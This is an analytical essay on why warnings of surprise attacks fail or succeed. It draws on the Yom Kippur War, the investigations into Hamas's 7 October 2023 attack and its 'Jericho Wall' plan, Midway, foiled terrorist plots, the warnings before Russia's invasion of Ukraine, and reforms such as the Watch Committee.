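A remedy for one failure can make another worse. Circulating every report more widely would probably have helped the FBI in 2001, but it would have given Zeira more material to explain away. A second group of analysts can challenge a dominant agency, but it can also let a leader who wants to protect a policy choose between estimates. Chan warned that a more pluralistic intelligence community might make the problems worse.

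Bar-Joseph and McDermott would rather screen and train people than reorganise agencies. That makes sense if a few officials did most of the harm, but Erik Dahl, who reviewed their book, is not sure that personality helps to explain the failure to anticipate the 11 September attacks. Bar-Joseph himself attributes that failure to a lack of imagination and an inability to piece together the available information.

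The remedy an inquiry recommends is poor evidence of what caused the failure, because its members may have favored that remedy beforehand. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* recounts that the former chief of staff Yigael Yadin examined Israel's intelligence services a decade before the war and wanted the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry to have substantial research staffs of their own. Nobody acted on his report. After the war he sat on the Agranat Commission, which recommended much the same thing.

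### In defence of ignoring odd reports

Betts repeats a story about an official who worked in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues told him war was coming, and every year he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. If he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96 per cent of the time.

Attacks are rare and odd reports are common, so an analyst who stopped expecting peace after every odd report would be wrong far more often than one who always expected it. People would also stop listening to her. The Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. Michael Handel told Betts that, after the May alarm, Elazar complained he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers and so could not persuade his colleagues when he was right.

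This is a good defence of what the analysts believed on most days, but a weaker one of what governments do, because a country can think war improbable and still prepare for it if a missed attack would do enough harm. Zeira had assured the army that he could give enough notice of all-out war for an orderly call-up of the reserves, and the army based its defence plans on that. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise.

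A person with a settled belief can also decide beforehand what evidence would change their mind. Zeira told the commission that he had done so, expecting the special listening devices to give him an unambiguous sign if his analysts were wrong. The plan was sensible, but it required him to switch the devices on in time. He held back because he did not think an attack was imminent and did not want to put the devices at risk.

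## What did the investigations of the 7 October 2023 attack find?

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after Egypt and Syria had. Israeli officers again had good information and an innocent explanation for it, and they had been reading versions of Hamas's plan for years. That morning Hamas fired more than 4,000 rockets, used cheap drones to knock out the surveillance system on the Gaza border, and sent several thousand fighters across in more than 100 places, according to *Bringing Politics Back In*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. The fighters overran the headquarters of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, and those of both its brigades, so the General Staff lost track of the battle.

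### "Jericho Wall" and its readers

Hamas leaders began discussing a large attack after their 2014 war with Israel, as the Israeli army later learned from captured documents and interrogations (Krämer, 2025, *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks*). Yahya Sinwar developed the idea after he took charge of Hamas in Gaza in 2017, and his head of operations, Raad Saad, turned it into a detailed plan. Saad then opposed carrying it out. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down, and he lost his post over the disagreement. To predict the attack, an Israeli analyst would have had to foresee that Hamas would overrule Saad.

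Israeli intelligence learned of Hamas's plan in stages. It received reports in 2016 and 2017 of a plan to break through the Gaza Division's defences, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, which relays the preliminary findings of an army inquiry. In April 2018 military intelligence circulated a paper describing an attack by six battalions and about 3,000 fighters. The army issued instructions that year to study the threat but did little else. Hamas updated the plan in 2019, and in the spring of 2022 Israel obtained the detailed version, which it code-named "Jericho Wall".

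That version began with a rocket barrage. Drones would then disable the cameras and automatic machine guns along the fence, and gunmen on paragliders and motorcycles would seize army posts and villages and take hostages. The plan gave no date, but intelligence officers understood that Hamas would choose a Saturday or a Jewish holiday, when fewer soldiers were on the border. The attack came on a Saturday that was also a Jewish holiday.

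The heads of military intelligence and Southern Command saw the document, as did the commanders of the Gaza Division and of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, said he first learned of it in late October 2023, although he had previously led both military intelligence and Southern Command. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the forces Hamas hoped to build one day. The Operations Directorate discussed the plan twice in 2022. That November, a Southern Command document of about 60 pages gave one page to a large attack above ground and called it a "raid".

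The scale of the plan made it hard to believe. Southern Command's most extreme scenario for an attack without warning involved several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. The General Staff worried more about Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets, and most intelligence resources went to those. The Gaza Division's intelligence staff circulated an analysis of Jericho Wall, with maps and diagrams, in May 2022. But according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, the division's intelligence officer is thought to have firmly rejected the possibility that Hamas would carry out the plan.

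Senior officers who read the 2022 version of Hamas's plan did not know about the earlier ones, so they treated it as new. Sources told Ynetnews that commanders might have asked for more troops if they had known Hamas had been working on the plan for five or six years. An organisation that repeatedly revises a plan and trains for it is more likely to intend to carry it out than one that has written a single ambitious plan, although armies do keep plans for wars they never fight.

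### V. and the warnings of 2023

The best-known warning came from a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 whom the Israeli press calls V. In July 2023 she reported that Hamas had just rehearsed an attack much like the one in Jericho Wall, and warned that the group was acquiring the means to mount it. She repeated the warning over the following weeks. According to The New York Times, her superiors dismissed the scenario as "totally imaginative". Testimony to the army's inquiry into Jericho Wall indicates that only two or three junior non-commissioned officers, including V., insisted that Hamas could act on the plan.

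*Bringing Politics Back In* quotes an e-mail written shortly before the attack by someone who thought Israel would probably not get enough warning to prevent it, and that the army should start planning how to limit the damage. The paper attributes the e-mail to a lookout on the border, but other accounts credit V. with a very similar message.

The lookouts, young women who watched the border from army bases, had also reported that Hamas was flying drones every day, some within 300 metres of the fence, and had built an exact replica of an Israeli observation post to practise on. Senior intelligence officers discounted these reports. On 19 September the Gaza Division distributed a report on Hamas units practising raids and the handling of hostages, yet its intelligence officials remained convinced there was "no chance" of a significant ground attack.

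Some officers had expected a smaller attack. Before the Day of Atonement, on 24–25 September, members of Southern Command thought Hamas was so likely to raid a few outposts that they recommended striking it first. The army's leaders refused but sent extra infantry battalions to the border, and no attack came. Less than two weeks later, the same commanders faced another set of ambiguous signs.

In the last weeks before the attack, the army also set up "red teams" to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Sinwar did not want an escalation.

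### The night of 6 October

Hamas had organised violent protests at the fence on Fridays throughout the summer, but Friday 6 October was so quiet that a duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in his daily report. Some commanders took the chance to leave the area, and others had their children with them on base for the holiday. The division had 671 soldiers on duty.

Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) lists the times that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published for its own actions that night. The other entries in the table come from the army's inquiry and press reports.

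| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday afternoon and evening | Hamas briefed dozens of fighters, then hundreds |
| 1:00 a.m. | The Shin Bet reported emergency preparations by Hamas, but also signs of restraint, and judged that Hamas did not want an escalation |
| 3:03 a.m. | It told other security bodies that several Hamas brigades were activating phone networks, which "could point to Hamas offensive activity" |
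| About 4:00 a.m. | Halevi consulted other generals, and they left the ground forces' alert level unchanged |
| 4:30 a.m. | Ronen Bar, the head of the Shin Bet, briefed his deputies, and a team went south in case of an infiltration |
| 6:15 a.m. | Someone briefed the prime minister's military secretary |
| About 6:30 a.m. | The attack began |

At least five warning signs reached military intelligence and Southern Command the night before the attack, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* and a later Ynetnews article drawing on newly declassified details. Dozens of SIM cards became active across Gaza, rocket units moved in unusual ways, and anti-tank units changed their deployment. Senior Hamas figures behaved suspiciously, and Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing, went into an underground emergency shelter.

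The clearest explanation on record is for why Shin Bet agents discounted the SIM cards. By the agency's count, Hamas gradually switched on 45 between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. The agents discounted them because a similar number had been switched on during the same period a year earlier, and no attack had followed.

One previous activation without an attack is a reason to doubt the sign, but it does not justify ignoring it. In the earlier example, an attack comes in one week of every 1,000. If Hamas activated phones like this before every attack and also in one ordinary week a year, the sign would raise the chance of an attack from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. The chance would be lower if such activations were more common, and officers did argue that similar incidents had occurred in earlier weeks and months.

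Officers used the same argument about the other four signs. Their second explanation was that Hamas was reacting to leaks from a cabinet meeting the week before, which had suggested that Israel was considering assassinating the group's leaders in Gaza. Fear of assassination would explain why Deif and other senior figures were taking precautions. It might also explain the rocket and anti-tank units, since a force that expects an attack gets ready to respond. The army's investigators described these explanations only in general terms, so matching them to particular signs is partly guesswork.

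The investigators criticised officers for judging the signs one at a time. But fear of assassination could have produced several of them, so combining them by Bayes' rule would have given less evidence of an attack than five independent signs. The officers of 1973 needed several unrelated explanations to dismiss the signs they saw, so the officers of 2023 had the better case on this point.

Their response is harder to defend. Southern Command planned to increase aerial surveillance the next day, and the air force received a request to prepare two drones, but nobody issued even the lowest level of intelligence alert. One reason was that Hamas watched Israeli movements, and officers feared that visible preparations would reveal how Israel was collecting its intelligence. This made a false alarm seem worse, because they might lose the source. Zeira had held back his listening devices in 1973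 for a similar reason.

The army's inquiry concluded that commanders could have raised readiness without exposing their sources. *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (Lappin, 2025) quotes Doron Avital, a former special forces commander, who says the army had neglected the dawn alert, in which soldiers wake early and are at high readiness around first light. When soldiers take this precaution every morning, the enemy cannot infer from it what intelligence has picked up overnight.

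### Four inquiries

The Israeli army published its first findings in February 2025. They covered its own conduct and drew no conclusions about individuals. The inquiry found that for years nobody had challenged the assessment of Hamas or discussed "what if we're wrong?" It identified the war of May 2021 as a turning point. Israel believed it had dealt Hamas a severe blow, but Hamas was encouraged, because it had won support in the region without facing a major ground operation. Hamas had considered using its invasion plan during that war. Tamir Hayman, a former head of military intelligence, said the inquiry explained a lot about what happened but not why it happened.

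It also found a serious failure to collect intelligence. Unit 8200 had concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and had a policy of not following lower-ranking commanders and fighters. Thousands of people in Gaza knew something was happening before dawn. One captured attacker said he had time to say goodbye to his family by phone and to tell his commander he was going back for a forgotten grenade launcher.

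In a March 2025 report, the Shin Bet admitted that it had obtained two versions of Hamas's attack plan, in 2018 and 2022, but had not treated them as a real threat. It had thought Hamas was trying to stir up violence in the West Bank, and that any major attack on Israel would come from several fronts at once. It had overestimated the border barrier, and it had few spies in Gaza after Hamas uncovered a botched Israeli operation there in 2018. The agency also blamed the government's policy of buying calm, under which Qatar sent millions of dollars to Gaza. It said Hamas diverted the money to its forces, but Qatar denied that its aid went to Hamas. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office replied that Ronen Bar, the head of the Shin Bet, should have woken Netanyahu the night before the attack.

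A committee of experts under Sami Turgeman, a former head of Southern Command, then checked the army's work, reviewing 25 inquiries and interviewing 80 officials. It reported in November 2025 and identified six main causes, including a false perception of Gaza and Hamas and the failure to engage with Jericho Wall. It also faulted each major command. For example, military intelligence had not kept track of Hamas's growing capabilities, and the Operations Directorate had not led preparations for a surprise war. In the year before the attack, Hamas had improved its ability to fire heavy rocket barrages, send explosive drones against observation posts and breach the barrier, and the army had not fully addressed these changes.

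The committee's most quoted conclusion is that the surprise did not come from a lack of information, "quite the opposite". It said direct intelligence "could and should" have led to an alert if people had analysed it properly. Hanan Shai, a retired colonel, told Lappin that this places too little blame on commanders, because he thinks explaining the situation is the commander's job.

The fourth inquiry, led by retired general Roni Numa, deals only with how the army handled Jericho Wall. It cannot investigate politicians, and it was still unfinished in July 2026, when Numa first spoke about it publicly. According to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre*, he said the plans had been "at our doorstep" for nearly a decade, and "we failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas". He was shocked that serious people had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists.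 His preliminary findings describe a belief that Hamas was deterred, which persisted through the tenures of three chiefs of staff and several heads of military intelligence.

Numa's team also has evidence from wartime investigations that Hamas came close to carrying out the plan at least twice before, around Passover and Israel's Independence Day in 2022 and 2023. Neither the Shin Bet nor military intelligence noticed at the time. In April 2022 the army did not yet have the detailed version of the plan, so it would not have known the attack's full scope.

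These near-attacks weaken one reason officers had for trusting their explanations. Earlier alarming signs had come to nothing, but in some cases that may have been because Hamas postponed an attack. Earlier press reports said that Hamas cancelled a Passover attack in 2023 after noticing changes in Israeli deployments, and that the army then recorded a false alarm. Those reports are hard to reconcile with the later finding that nobody in Israel had detected the danger, unless the deployments changed for another reason.

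### Were the signals lost in noise?

Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor fits the night of 6 October fairly well. The warning signs were ambiguous and mixed with many reassuring ones, and the decision-makers saw only some of the information. The air force commander heard nothing, and the head of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, received an update but did not join the discussion. The army's inquiry thought that a single authority with all the information would probably have issued an alert. That is doubtful, because Haliva reportedly said later that if he had taken part, he would have concluded that Hamas was probably holding a drill and that the matter could wait until morning.

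The account fits the preceding years much less well. Kahn could object that no message before Pearl Harbor mentioned the target, but Israel had a document that named the target and described the method. It had also watched Hamas rehearse, and lacked only the date. V. gave her warnings before the attack, so hindsight did not influence them. Her superiors had the same material but rejected her conclusion because they did not believe Hamas could or would carry out the plan.

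Israeli analysts already believed that Hamas was deterred, so when it stayed out of Israel's short operations against another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and 2023, they took its restraint as further evidence. But an organisation saving a surprise for a bigger occasion would also have stayed out, as Axelrod's model predicts.

The Turgeman committee is right about strategic warning. It is less convincing about tactical warning, because Israel lacked the information its officers needed to understand the activity that night. Hundreds of fighters had received their orders by Friday evening, but Unit 8200 was not monitoring people at their level. The conception led to this gap too, since an agency that expects rockets ordered by a few leaders has little reason to listen to squad commanders.

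### Did politics keep the belief in place?

*Bringing Politics Back In* argues that psychology and organisation explain only part of the surprise. In its account, Netanyahu had his own reasons to accept that Hamas was deterred. Hamas's rule in Gaza suited him because it kept the Palestinians divided and made a Palestinian state less likely. A quiet Gaza also suited the far-right parties that joined his coalition in December 2022, because they cared most about settlements in the West Bank.

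The article's best evidence is that Netanyahu held warnings to a higher standard of proof than reassurances. In the summer of 2023, the leaders of two intelligence agencies warned him that Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas saw Israel's internal conflict over the government's agenda as weakness and might go to war. He discounted this warning, which threatened his agenda, and signalled that he wanted detailed information to support any future warning. He did not ask for the same proof when intelligence officers told him that Hamas was deterred.

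That pattern is suggestive, but the belief did not depend on this coalition. Officers dismissed the detailed plan when it arrived in the spring of 2022, under Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid's government. Netanyahu's policy may have helped establish the belief during his earlier governments, and it gave him no reason to question that belief in 2023. But the policy does not explain why Gaza Division officers, who would be the first to suffer from a mistake, were so sure. The summer warnings were also about war in general, and acting on them would not necessarily have meant sending more troops to Gaza.

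What Netanyahu knew is in dispute. Ta Nea's *Αποκάλυψη Ynet* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of an Israeli press report, says military intelligence sent the April 2018 paper to Netanyahu's military secretary, and that such papers went into a folder of material Netanyahu had to read himself. Netanyahu told the state comptroller, Israel's government auditor, that he had never received or heard about "Jericho Wall". That name dates only from 2022, but he also denied receiving any information that such a plan existed. Yet in the same reply he said officials had told him that Hamas was incapable of carrying out "such an idea", which seems to conflict with that denial.

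Netanyahu also denies that foreign governments warned him. Egyptian officials said soon after the attack that their intelligence minister, Abbas Kamel, had phoned him ten days before it to say that Hamas was likely to do something "unusual". In the autumn of 2026 the newspaper Haaretz published part of a book by Shlomi Eldar and Ruth Yuval, who claim that the president of the United Arab Emirates also called him less than two weeks before the attack to warn that Sinwar was planning a large operation. The Irish Times reports that Yoav Gallant, the defence minister at the time, says Netanyahu never told him or the chief of staff about either warning. Netanyahu called the reports fake news meant to damage him before an election. He also implied that intelligence chiefs had deliberately misinformed him, and Bar sued him for defamation.

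Neither reported warning gave a date or place, so Israel would have learned no more about the attack from them than it already knew from Jericho Wall. But they would have been evidence that Hamas intended to attack, which the sceptics doubted, and would have come from governments with no stake in Israel's estimate. If the calls took place and Netanyahu kept them to himself, he withheld evidence from the people best able to connect it with the exercises and the plan. No inquiry with access to both sides has established whether the calls took place.

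### The missing state commission

A state commission of inquiry, Israel's most powerful form of investigation, could settle some of this. It can summon witnesses, and the president of the Supreme Court appoints its members. Netanyahu said in October 2023 that everyone would have to answer questions after the war, "including me". He later objected to the way judges choose the members and proposed a panel split equally between coalition and opposition. Ynetnews reports that a bill for an alternative commission passed its first reading in July 2026 but lapsed when parliament dissolved.

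In the election of 27 October 2026, Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority, winning 53 of 120 seats. Gadi Eisenkot's bloc, which had promised a state commission, won 48, and Arab-led parties won 19. Eisenkot could not immediately form a government, and under existing law only a government can set up a state commission. Bereaved families were angry when his bloc turned to other legislation first (Levaton, *Eisenkot bloc puts Oct. 7 probe on backburner*).

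On 25 November parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill that would create the commission by law. This was the first of four votes the bill needs, according to Arab News' *Israeli opposition advances October 7 attack probe opposed by Netanyahu*. Netanyahu, still in office as caretaker, called the bill "a tool for political elimination". On 4 December he changed course and offered to accept a state commission under a "mutually agreed-upon judge" if Eisenkot joined him in a unity government, according to The Times of Israel's *Eisenkot* (2026). Eisenkot responded that Netanyahu was saying something different in private. Critics suspected that Netanyahu would use the choice of judge to block the commission.

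Karmel reports in *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures* that the bill provides for a commission of five members and an interim report within a year of its creation. The commission would examine events from the end of the 2014 war to January 2026. That period includes most of Netanyahu's recent years in power and Eisenkot's own term as chief of staff, from 2015 to 2019, when the first reports of the plan arrived.

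## When has warning worked, and why?

Inquiries such as those into 7 October start from a disaster and work backwards. But a fault found in every warning failure may be just as common when warning succeeds. If rival agencies quarrelled before ten surprise attacks, and also before ten attacks they foresaw, the quarrels do not explain the surprises. In the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, Erik Dahl, a political scientist and former naval intelligence officer, argues that American reforms after 2001 tried to fix the wrong problems because most studies had looked only at attacks that succeeded.

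### Midway, June 1942

The best-documented success came against the Japanese navy, six months after Pearl Harbor. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto planned to seize Midway, a small American atoll north-west of Hawaii, and to destroy the US Pacific Fleet when it came to the rescue. By then the Americans could read part of JN-25, the naval code they had been unable to read in December.

Parker (1993), in *A Priceless Advantage*, traces how American codebreakers worked out which target Japanese messages meant by "AF". In March 1942 codebreakers on Corregidor matched AF with Midway. Units in Melbourne and Hawaii agreed, partly because Japanese labels beginning with A stood for American places. The navy's codebreaking headquarters in Washington did not think AF was a place, and others in Washington suggested Samoa, the American west coast or Hawaii.

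Jasper Holmes, an officer in the Hawaii unit, proposed a way to test whether "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. The unit used an undersea cable, which the Japanese could not tap, to tell Midway to report a water shortage by uncoded radio. Japanese listeners picked up the report and told Tokyo that AF was short of water. The Melbourne unit circulated a translation of their message on 22 May, which ended the argument. Parker had found no direct evidence of the trick in the files, but Donald Showers, a retired admiral, then wrote to him that as an ensign in 1942 he had sat at the next desk and heard Holmes suggest it (Parker, in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*). The test worked so well because the Japanese message was very likely if AF was Midway and almost impossible if it was not. Few signs of an attack are nearly as informative, and the analysts had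 produced this one themselves.

The Americans worked out the date last. On 25 May the Hawaii unit solved the cipher that the Japanese used for dates and applied it to older messages. Its head, Commander Joseph Rochefort, predicted attacks on the Aleutian Islands off Alaska on 3 June and on Midway on 4 June. Two days later Japan changed its main cipher, and the Americans could read almost nothing sent after that. If Japan had made the change a week earlier, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, might have known the target but not the day.

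Nimitz's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, told him to expect the Japanese carriers from a bearing of 325 degrees. According to History Is Now Magazine, Layton thought patrols could sight them about 175 miles from Midway at around 6 a.m. At 6:04 on 4 June, a patrol aircraft spotted two carriers and reported many planes heading for Midway from 320 degrees, 150 miles out.

This forecast came from incomplete evidence. Nimitz told Washington that the navy was intercepting about 60 per cent of the messages it could have intercepted and decoding 40 per cent of those, or roughly a quarter of the total. His analysts also failed to detect the battleships Yamamoto was bringing up behind the carriers. But they knew enough for Nimitz to put his ships in the right place. Japan had sent more than 200 vessels to the two operations, and the Americans had 73. At Midway itself, the Americans had three carriers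 to Japan's four, but more aircraft counting those based on the island. Japan lost all four carriers in the battle.

### Why did Nimitz act?

American warning worked at Midway despite many of the problems that people blame for Pearl Harbor. Washington and Hawaii disagreed, and analysts in Washington often did not know what the commanders had decided. Admiral Richmond Turner, the navy's chief war planner, told the codebreakers to assume that his views on the Japanese chain of command were correct. So these problems are not enough to make a warning fail.

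They did less harm this time partly because Rochefort went around the official system. According to Pruitt, writing for History.com, Rochefort was supposed to report through Washington but took his findings straight to Layton, a friend he had spent three years with in Japan, learning Japanese. Nimitz trusted both men and kept to their dates over his own staff's objections.

Under the threshold rule, Nimitz also had good reason to act without being certain that they were right. Safford, the codebreaker who believed in the "winds" broadcast, records the argument for preparing in *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020). If the fleet prepared and no attack came, it would look silly but have time to refuel and return to its stations. If it did not prepare and the Japanese struck, it would suffer a second Pearl Harbor.

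Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded the force defending Alaska, did not believe the same intelligence. Nimitz sent him a survey of the Japanese northern force and a timetable for its attack, but Theobald suspected a trick to lure him westward and stationed his main force 400 miles south of its base at Kodiak. Japanese carrier aircraft bombed Dutch Harbor, in the Aleutians, on 3 June, as Rochefort had predicted. Both admirals remembered Pearl Harbor and relied on the same codebreakers, so neither the shock of that attack nor the quality of the intelligence can explain why only Nimitz believed it. It may have mattered that Theobald had just arrived in Alaska and had not spent months working beside Layton, as Nimitz had.

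The Japanese had a warning too. Their listeners noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were marked urgent, and suspected that an American task force was at sea. Yamamoto had this information on his flagship but did not send it to his carriers, either because he would not break radio silence or because he assumed they had heard it from Tokyo.

Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, compared Midway with Pearl Harbor and attributed the different results mainly to better intelligence before Midway. Betts (1989), in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy*, disputed this, in keeping with his view that warnings fail mainly because leaders don't believe them.

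Midway gives some support to both Levite and Betts. Nimitz could hardly have placed his carriers using only the kind of evidence available in December 1941, which favours Levite, while Theobald's disbelief favours Betts. The comparison with Pearl Harbor is also uneven, because Japan and the United States were already at war by June 1942. Nimitz had to decide where and when Japan would strike next, but the officers of 1941 also had to believe that it would attack American territory at all. Midway is therefore better evidence about warning during a war than about warning that a war is about to start.

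### Dahl's failed plots

Dahl thinks prevention needs both precise tactical warning and leaders who are ready to listen. He gives much less weight to broad strategic warning, since the United States had plenty of it before Pearl Harbor and 11 September 2001. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, reports his example of a warning to the Federal Aviation Administration that terrorists might use airliners as bombs. Officials were not convinced because nobody had solid evidence of an actual plot.

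In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010 to find out what stops attacks. He used press reports, government statements and court records, and left out Iraq and Afghanistan. He counted an attack as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if it killed none of its intended victims and did no significant damage. Plotters planned 103 of them mainly in the United States or against targets there, and 73 overseas.

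Most of the plots failed because the authorities learned exactly what a particular group was planning, usually through informants, tips from the public or surveillance, and not because an analyst connected scattered clues. In 2006 and 2007, for example, a group of men planned to attack Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. When they took a video to a shop to have it copied, a clerk saw them in it firing weapons and calling for jihad. The FBI put two informants into the group and arrested the men when they tried to buy machine guns.

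Dahl's most useful comparison is between two plots in New York. In February 1993 Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center. A few months later the FBI arrested another group as it mixed explosives for attacks on the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels. The same agencies handled both cases, so reorganisation cannot explain the improvement. Dahl credits the first bombing, which pushed investigators to look for similar groups and made senior officials listen. But the FBI also had an informant in the second group, so the comparison does not show which of Dahl's two conditions mattered more.

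As Dahl admits, his list of 176 plots contains only one kind of outcome, the same flaw he criticises in other studies. Police may have had informants in cells that went on to kill people, and his data cannot show how often. The list may also include plots that were never going to happen. Terrorists talk about far more attacks than they attempt, and one study of people American authorities had labelled international terrorists found that only about one case in five ended in a conviction. A later project, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, is better designed to answer the question because it compares failed and foiled plots with completed ones, 121 in the United States and 314 in allied countries.

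*Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, a review of Dahl's 2013 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, notes that military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information if they trust its source. Police and prosecutors need a case that will stand up in court, so they tend to set ambiguous reports aside. Terrorism cases may therefore make precise warning look more necessary than it is for an army.

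The main practical difficulty is that precise warning is the hardest kind to get, because attackers guard details such as the date and the target most closely. The codebreakers of 1942 got both, with help from a well-timed breakthrough. Israel had Hamas's plan for more than a year but not the date. Dahl accepts that the intelligence needed to stop the next attack has probably not been collected yet. He recommends more aggressive collection at home, which he says calls for a serious debate about civil liberties. That approach works better against a small group that shops, talks and recruits within reach of the police than against a foreign leader who has told only a few people what he intends.

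### Ukraine, 2021–2022

Western governments published unusually precise warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Their intelligence agencies had seen signs of a possible attack since late 2021. According to Cohen and O'Brien (2024), they released their conclusions partly to deter Russia and partly to build Western resolve. In December 2021 American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. In January the British government named a Ukrainian politician whom it said Moscow was considering to head a puppet government in Kyiv. In February the Americans said Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (2022) calls such releases "prebuttals", because they discredited a false story before Russia could tell it. The CIA director also flew to Moscow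 to deliver the warning in person.

Many people in Kyiv still found it hard to believe that Russia would invade. Russia had massed troops near the border in the spring of 2021 without invading, so the new build-up could have been another attempt at pressure. Warnings also did harm in Ukraine, where President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in late January 2022 that talk of imminent war was spreading panic and hurting the economy. Washington could issue warnings without causing the same harm at home. But Ukraine stood to lose far more from a missed attack, so its leaders had a stronger reason than anyone to prepare even when the evidence was uncertain.

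Some of the doubt in Paris came from distrust of American intelligence. Ikani quotes a French insider who said his colleagues considered it prone to political manipulation. But the French also had reasons to doubt that Russia would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, said after the invasion that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to come at a monstrous cost and had thought Russia had other options.

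The French were right about how much an invasion would hurt Russia but wrong to think this would deter it, as the CIA was wrong about the Soviet Union before the Cuban missile crisis. Those who foresaw the invasion made a different mistake. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* finds that leading experts badly misjudged Russian and Ukrainian military strength, and Cohen and O'Brien say that Ukraine's effective resistance surprised American intelligence. Expecting the invasion to succeed may have made it easier to believe it would happen, in which case the warning succeeded partly because of a mistake.

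The warning did not stop the war, and Ukraine ordered a general mobilisation only after the invasion had begun. The Cipher Brief argues that Western governments' policy response never matched the clarity of the intelligence. But the warning did make it harder for Russia to present the invasion as a reaction to Ukrainian aggression, and it gave the United States and its allies time to agree on what to do. How much that time helped is uncertain, because an invasion on that scale would probably have united most of them anyway.

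### Degrees of success

Ikani grades analysis, communication and reception separately, so the same warning can be a success in Washington and a failure in Kyiv, Paris and Berlin. The five grades are full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure and complete failure.

Her account of Russian interference in the 2016 American election shows why the separation is useful. American agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee's computers. An FBI agent then called the committee's switchboard and was transferred to a general help desk. The employee who eventually took his call doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully for nine months, and by then the hackers had the e-mails. Calling this an "intelligence failure" would lead reformers to look for faults in the analysts' work, even though the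 analysts had done their job.

| Case | Analysis | Communication | Reception by leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference, 2016 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| European Union before Russia annexed Crimea, 2014 | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |
| Ukraine 2022, in Washington | Full success | Full success | Full success |
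| Ukraine 2022, the American warning in Kyiv, Paris and Berlin | Full success | Full success | Significant failure |

Ikani grades the first three cases in detail and treats Washington in 2022 as an example of full success. The last row applies her definitions to governments she does not grade, and the result depends on whose analysis counts, because the American analysis was accurate but the French services' own was not. The Crimean case suggests that Europe's doubts in 2022 were partly habit. The foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden had warned their colleagues for months before Russia took the peninsula, and other officials dismissed them as hawks.

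The grades were given after the event, so they are open to hindsight bias, and they measure how well people handled a warning rather than how much harm it prevented. Washington's full marks for analysis are also generous. Ikani grades analysis on whether analysts judged the threat accurately, and the Americans did foresee the attack. But a government that expects a country to fall within days has little reason to send it weapons for a long war, so misjudging what will follow an attack can weaken the response almost as much as failing to foresee it.

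## Which reforms of warning systems have been tried, and do they help?

Governments often reorganise their warning services after a surprise attack, but they can rarely tell whether the change worked. If a country suffers surprise attacks at random times, once in 25 years on average, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through the next 25 years without one even if its reforms achieve nothing. More useful evidence comes from how reformed services behaved in particular crises, and from experiments on individual warning tasks, such as weighing evidence or estimating a probability.

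### Warning staffs and lists of indicators

The simplest reform is to assign a few people only to watch for an attack. The United States did this in 1950 with an interagency committee, later called the Watch Committee. Its staff listed the steps an enemy would have to take before attacking, looked for them in incoming reports and recorded what they found over months. This costs little because the staff is small.

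The committee began by misjudging whether China would intervene in Korea. On 3 October 1950 China warned, through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, that it would. Grabo recounts in *Strategic Warning* that American analysts expected China to act early, while North Korea still had territory to save. As the weeks passed and North Korean resistance collapsed, they grew more confident that China had missed its chance. In the week before the first clash with Chinese troops on 26 October, the committee stated that China had probably decided against open intervention, and that this was becoming more likely.

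Grabo, who worked for the committee for 25 years, found that evidence of an attack often gets worse as the attack approaches, and she thought such errors came from assuming that it gets better. An American national estimate of 1966 relied on that assumption when it said that intelligence would probably give no warning of a Soviet attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all. But an army moves its divisions and supplies weeks ahead, when satellites and agents can see them. The last days are mostly staff meetings, final orders and short moves at night, and may even look like a lull.

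She therefore wanted analysts to judge early whether an attack was probable, even if they could not yet say when. The Japanese managed this in 1945. They watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for seven months, concluded that the Soviet Union would attack their army in Manchuria, and correctly judged that Soviet forces would be ready at any time after 1 August. They still had no immediate warning when the attack came on the night of 8 August.

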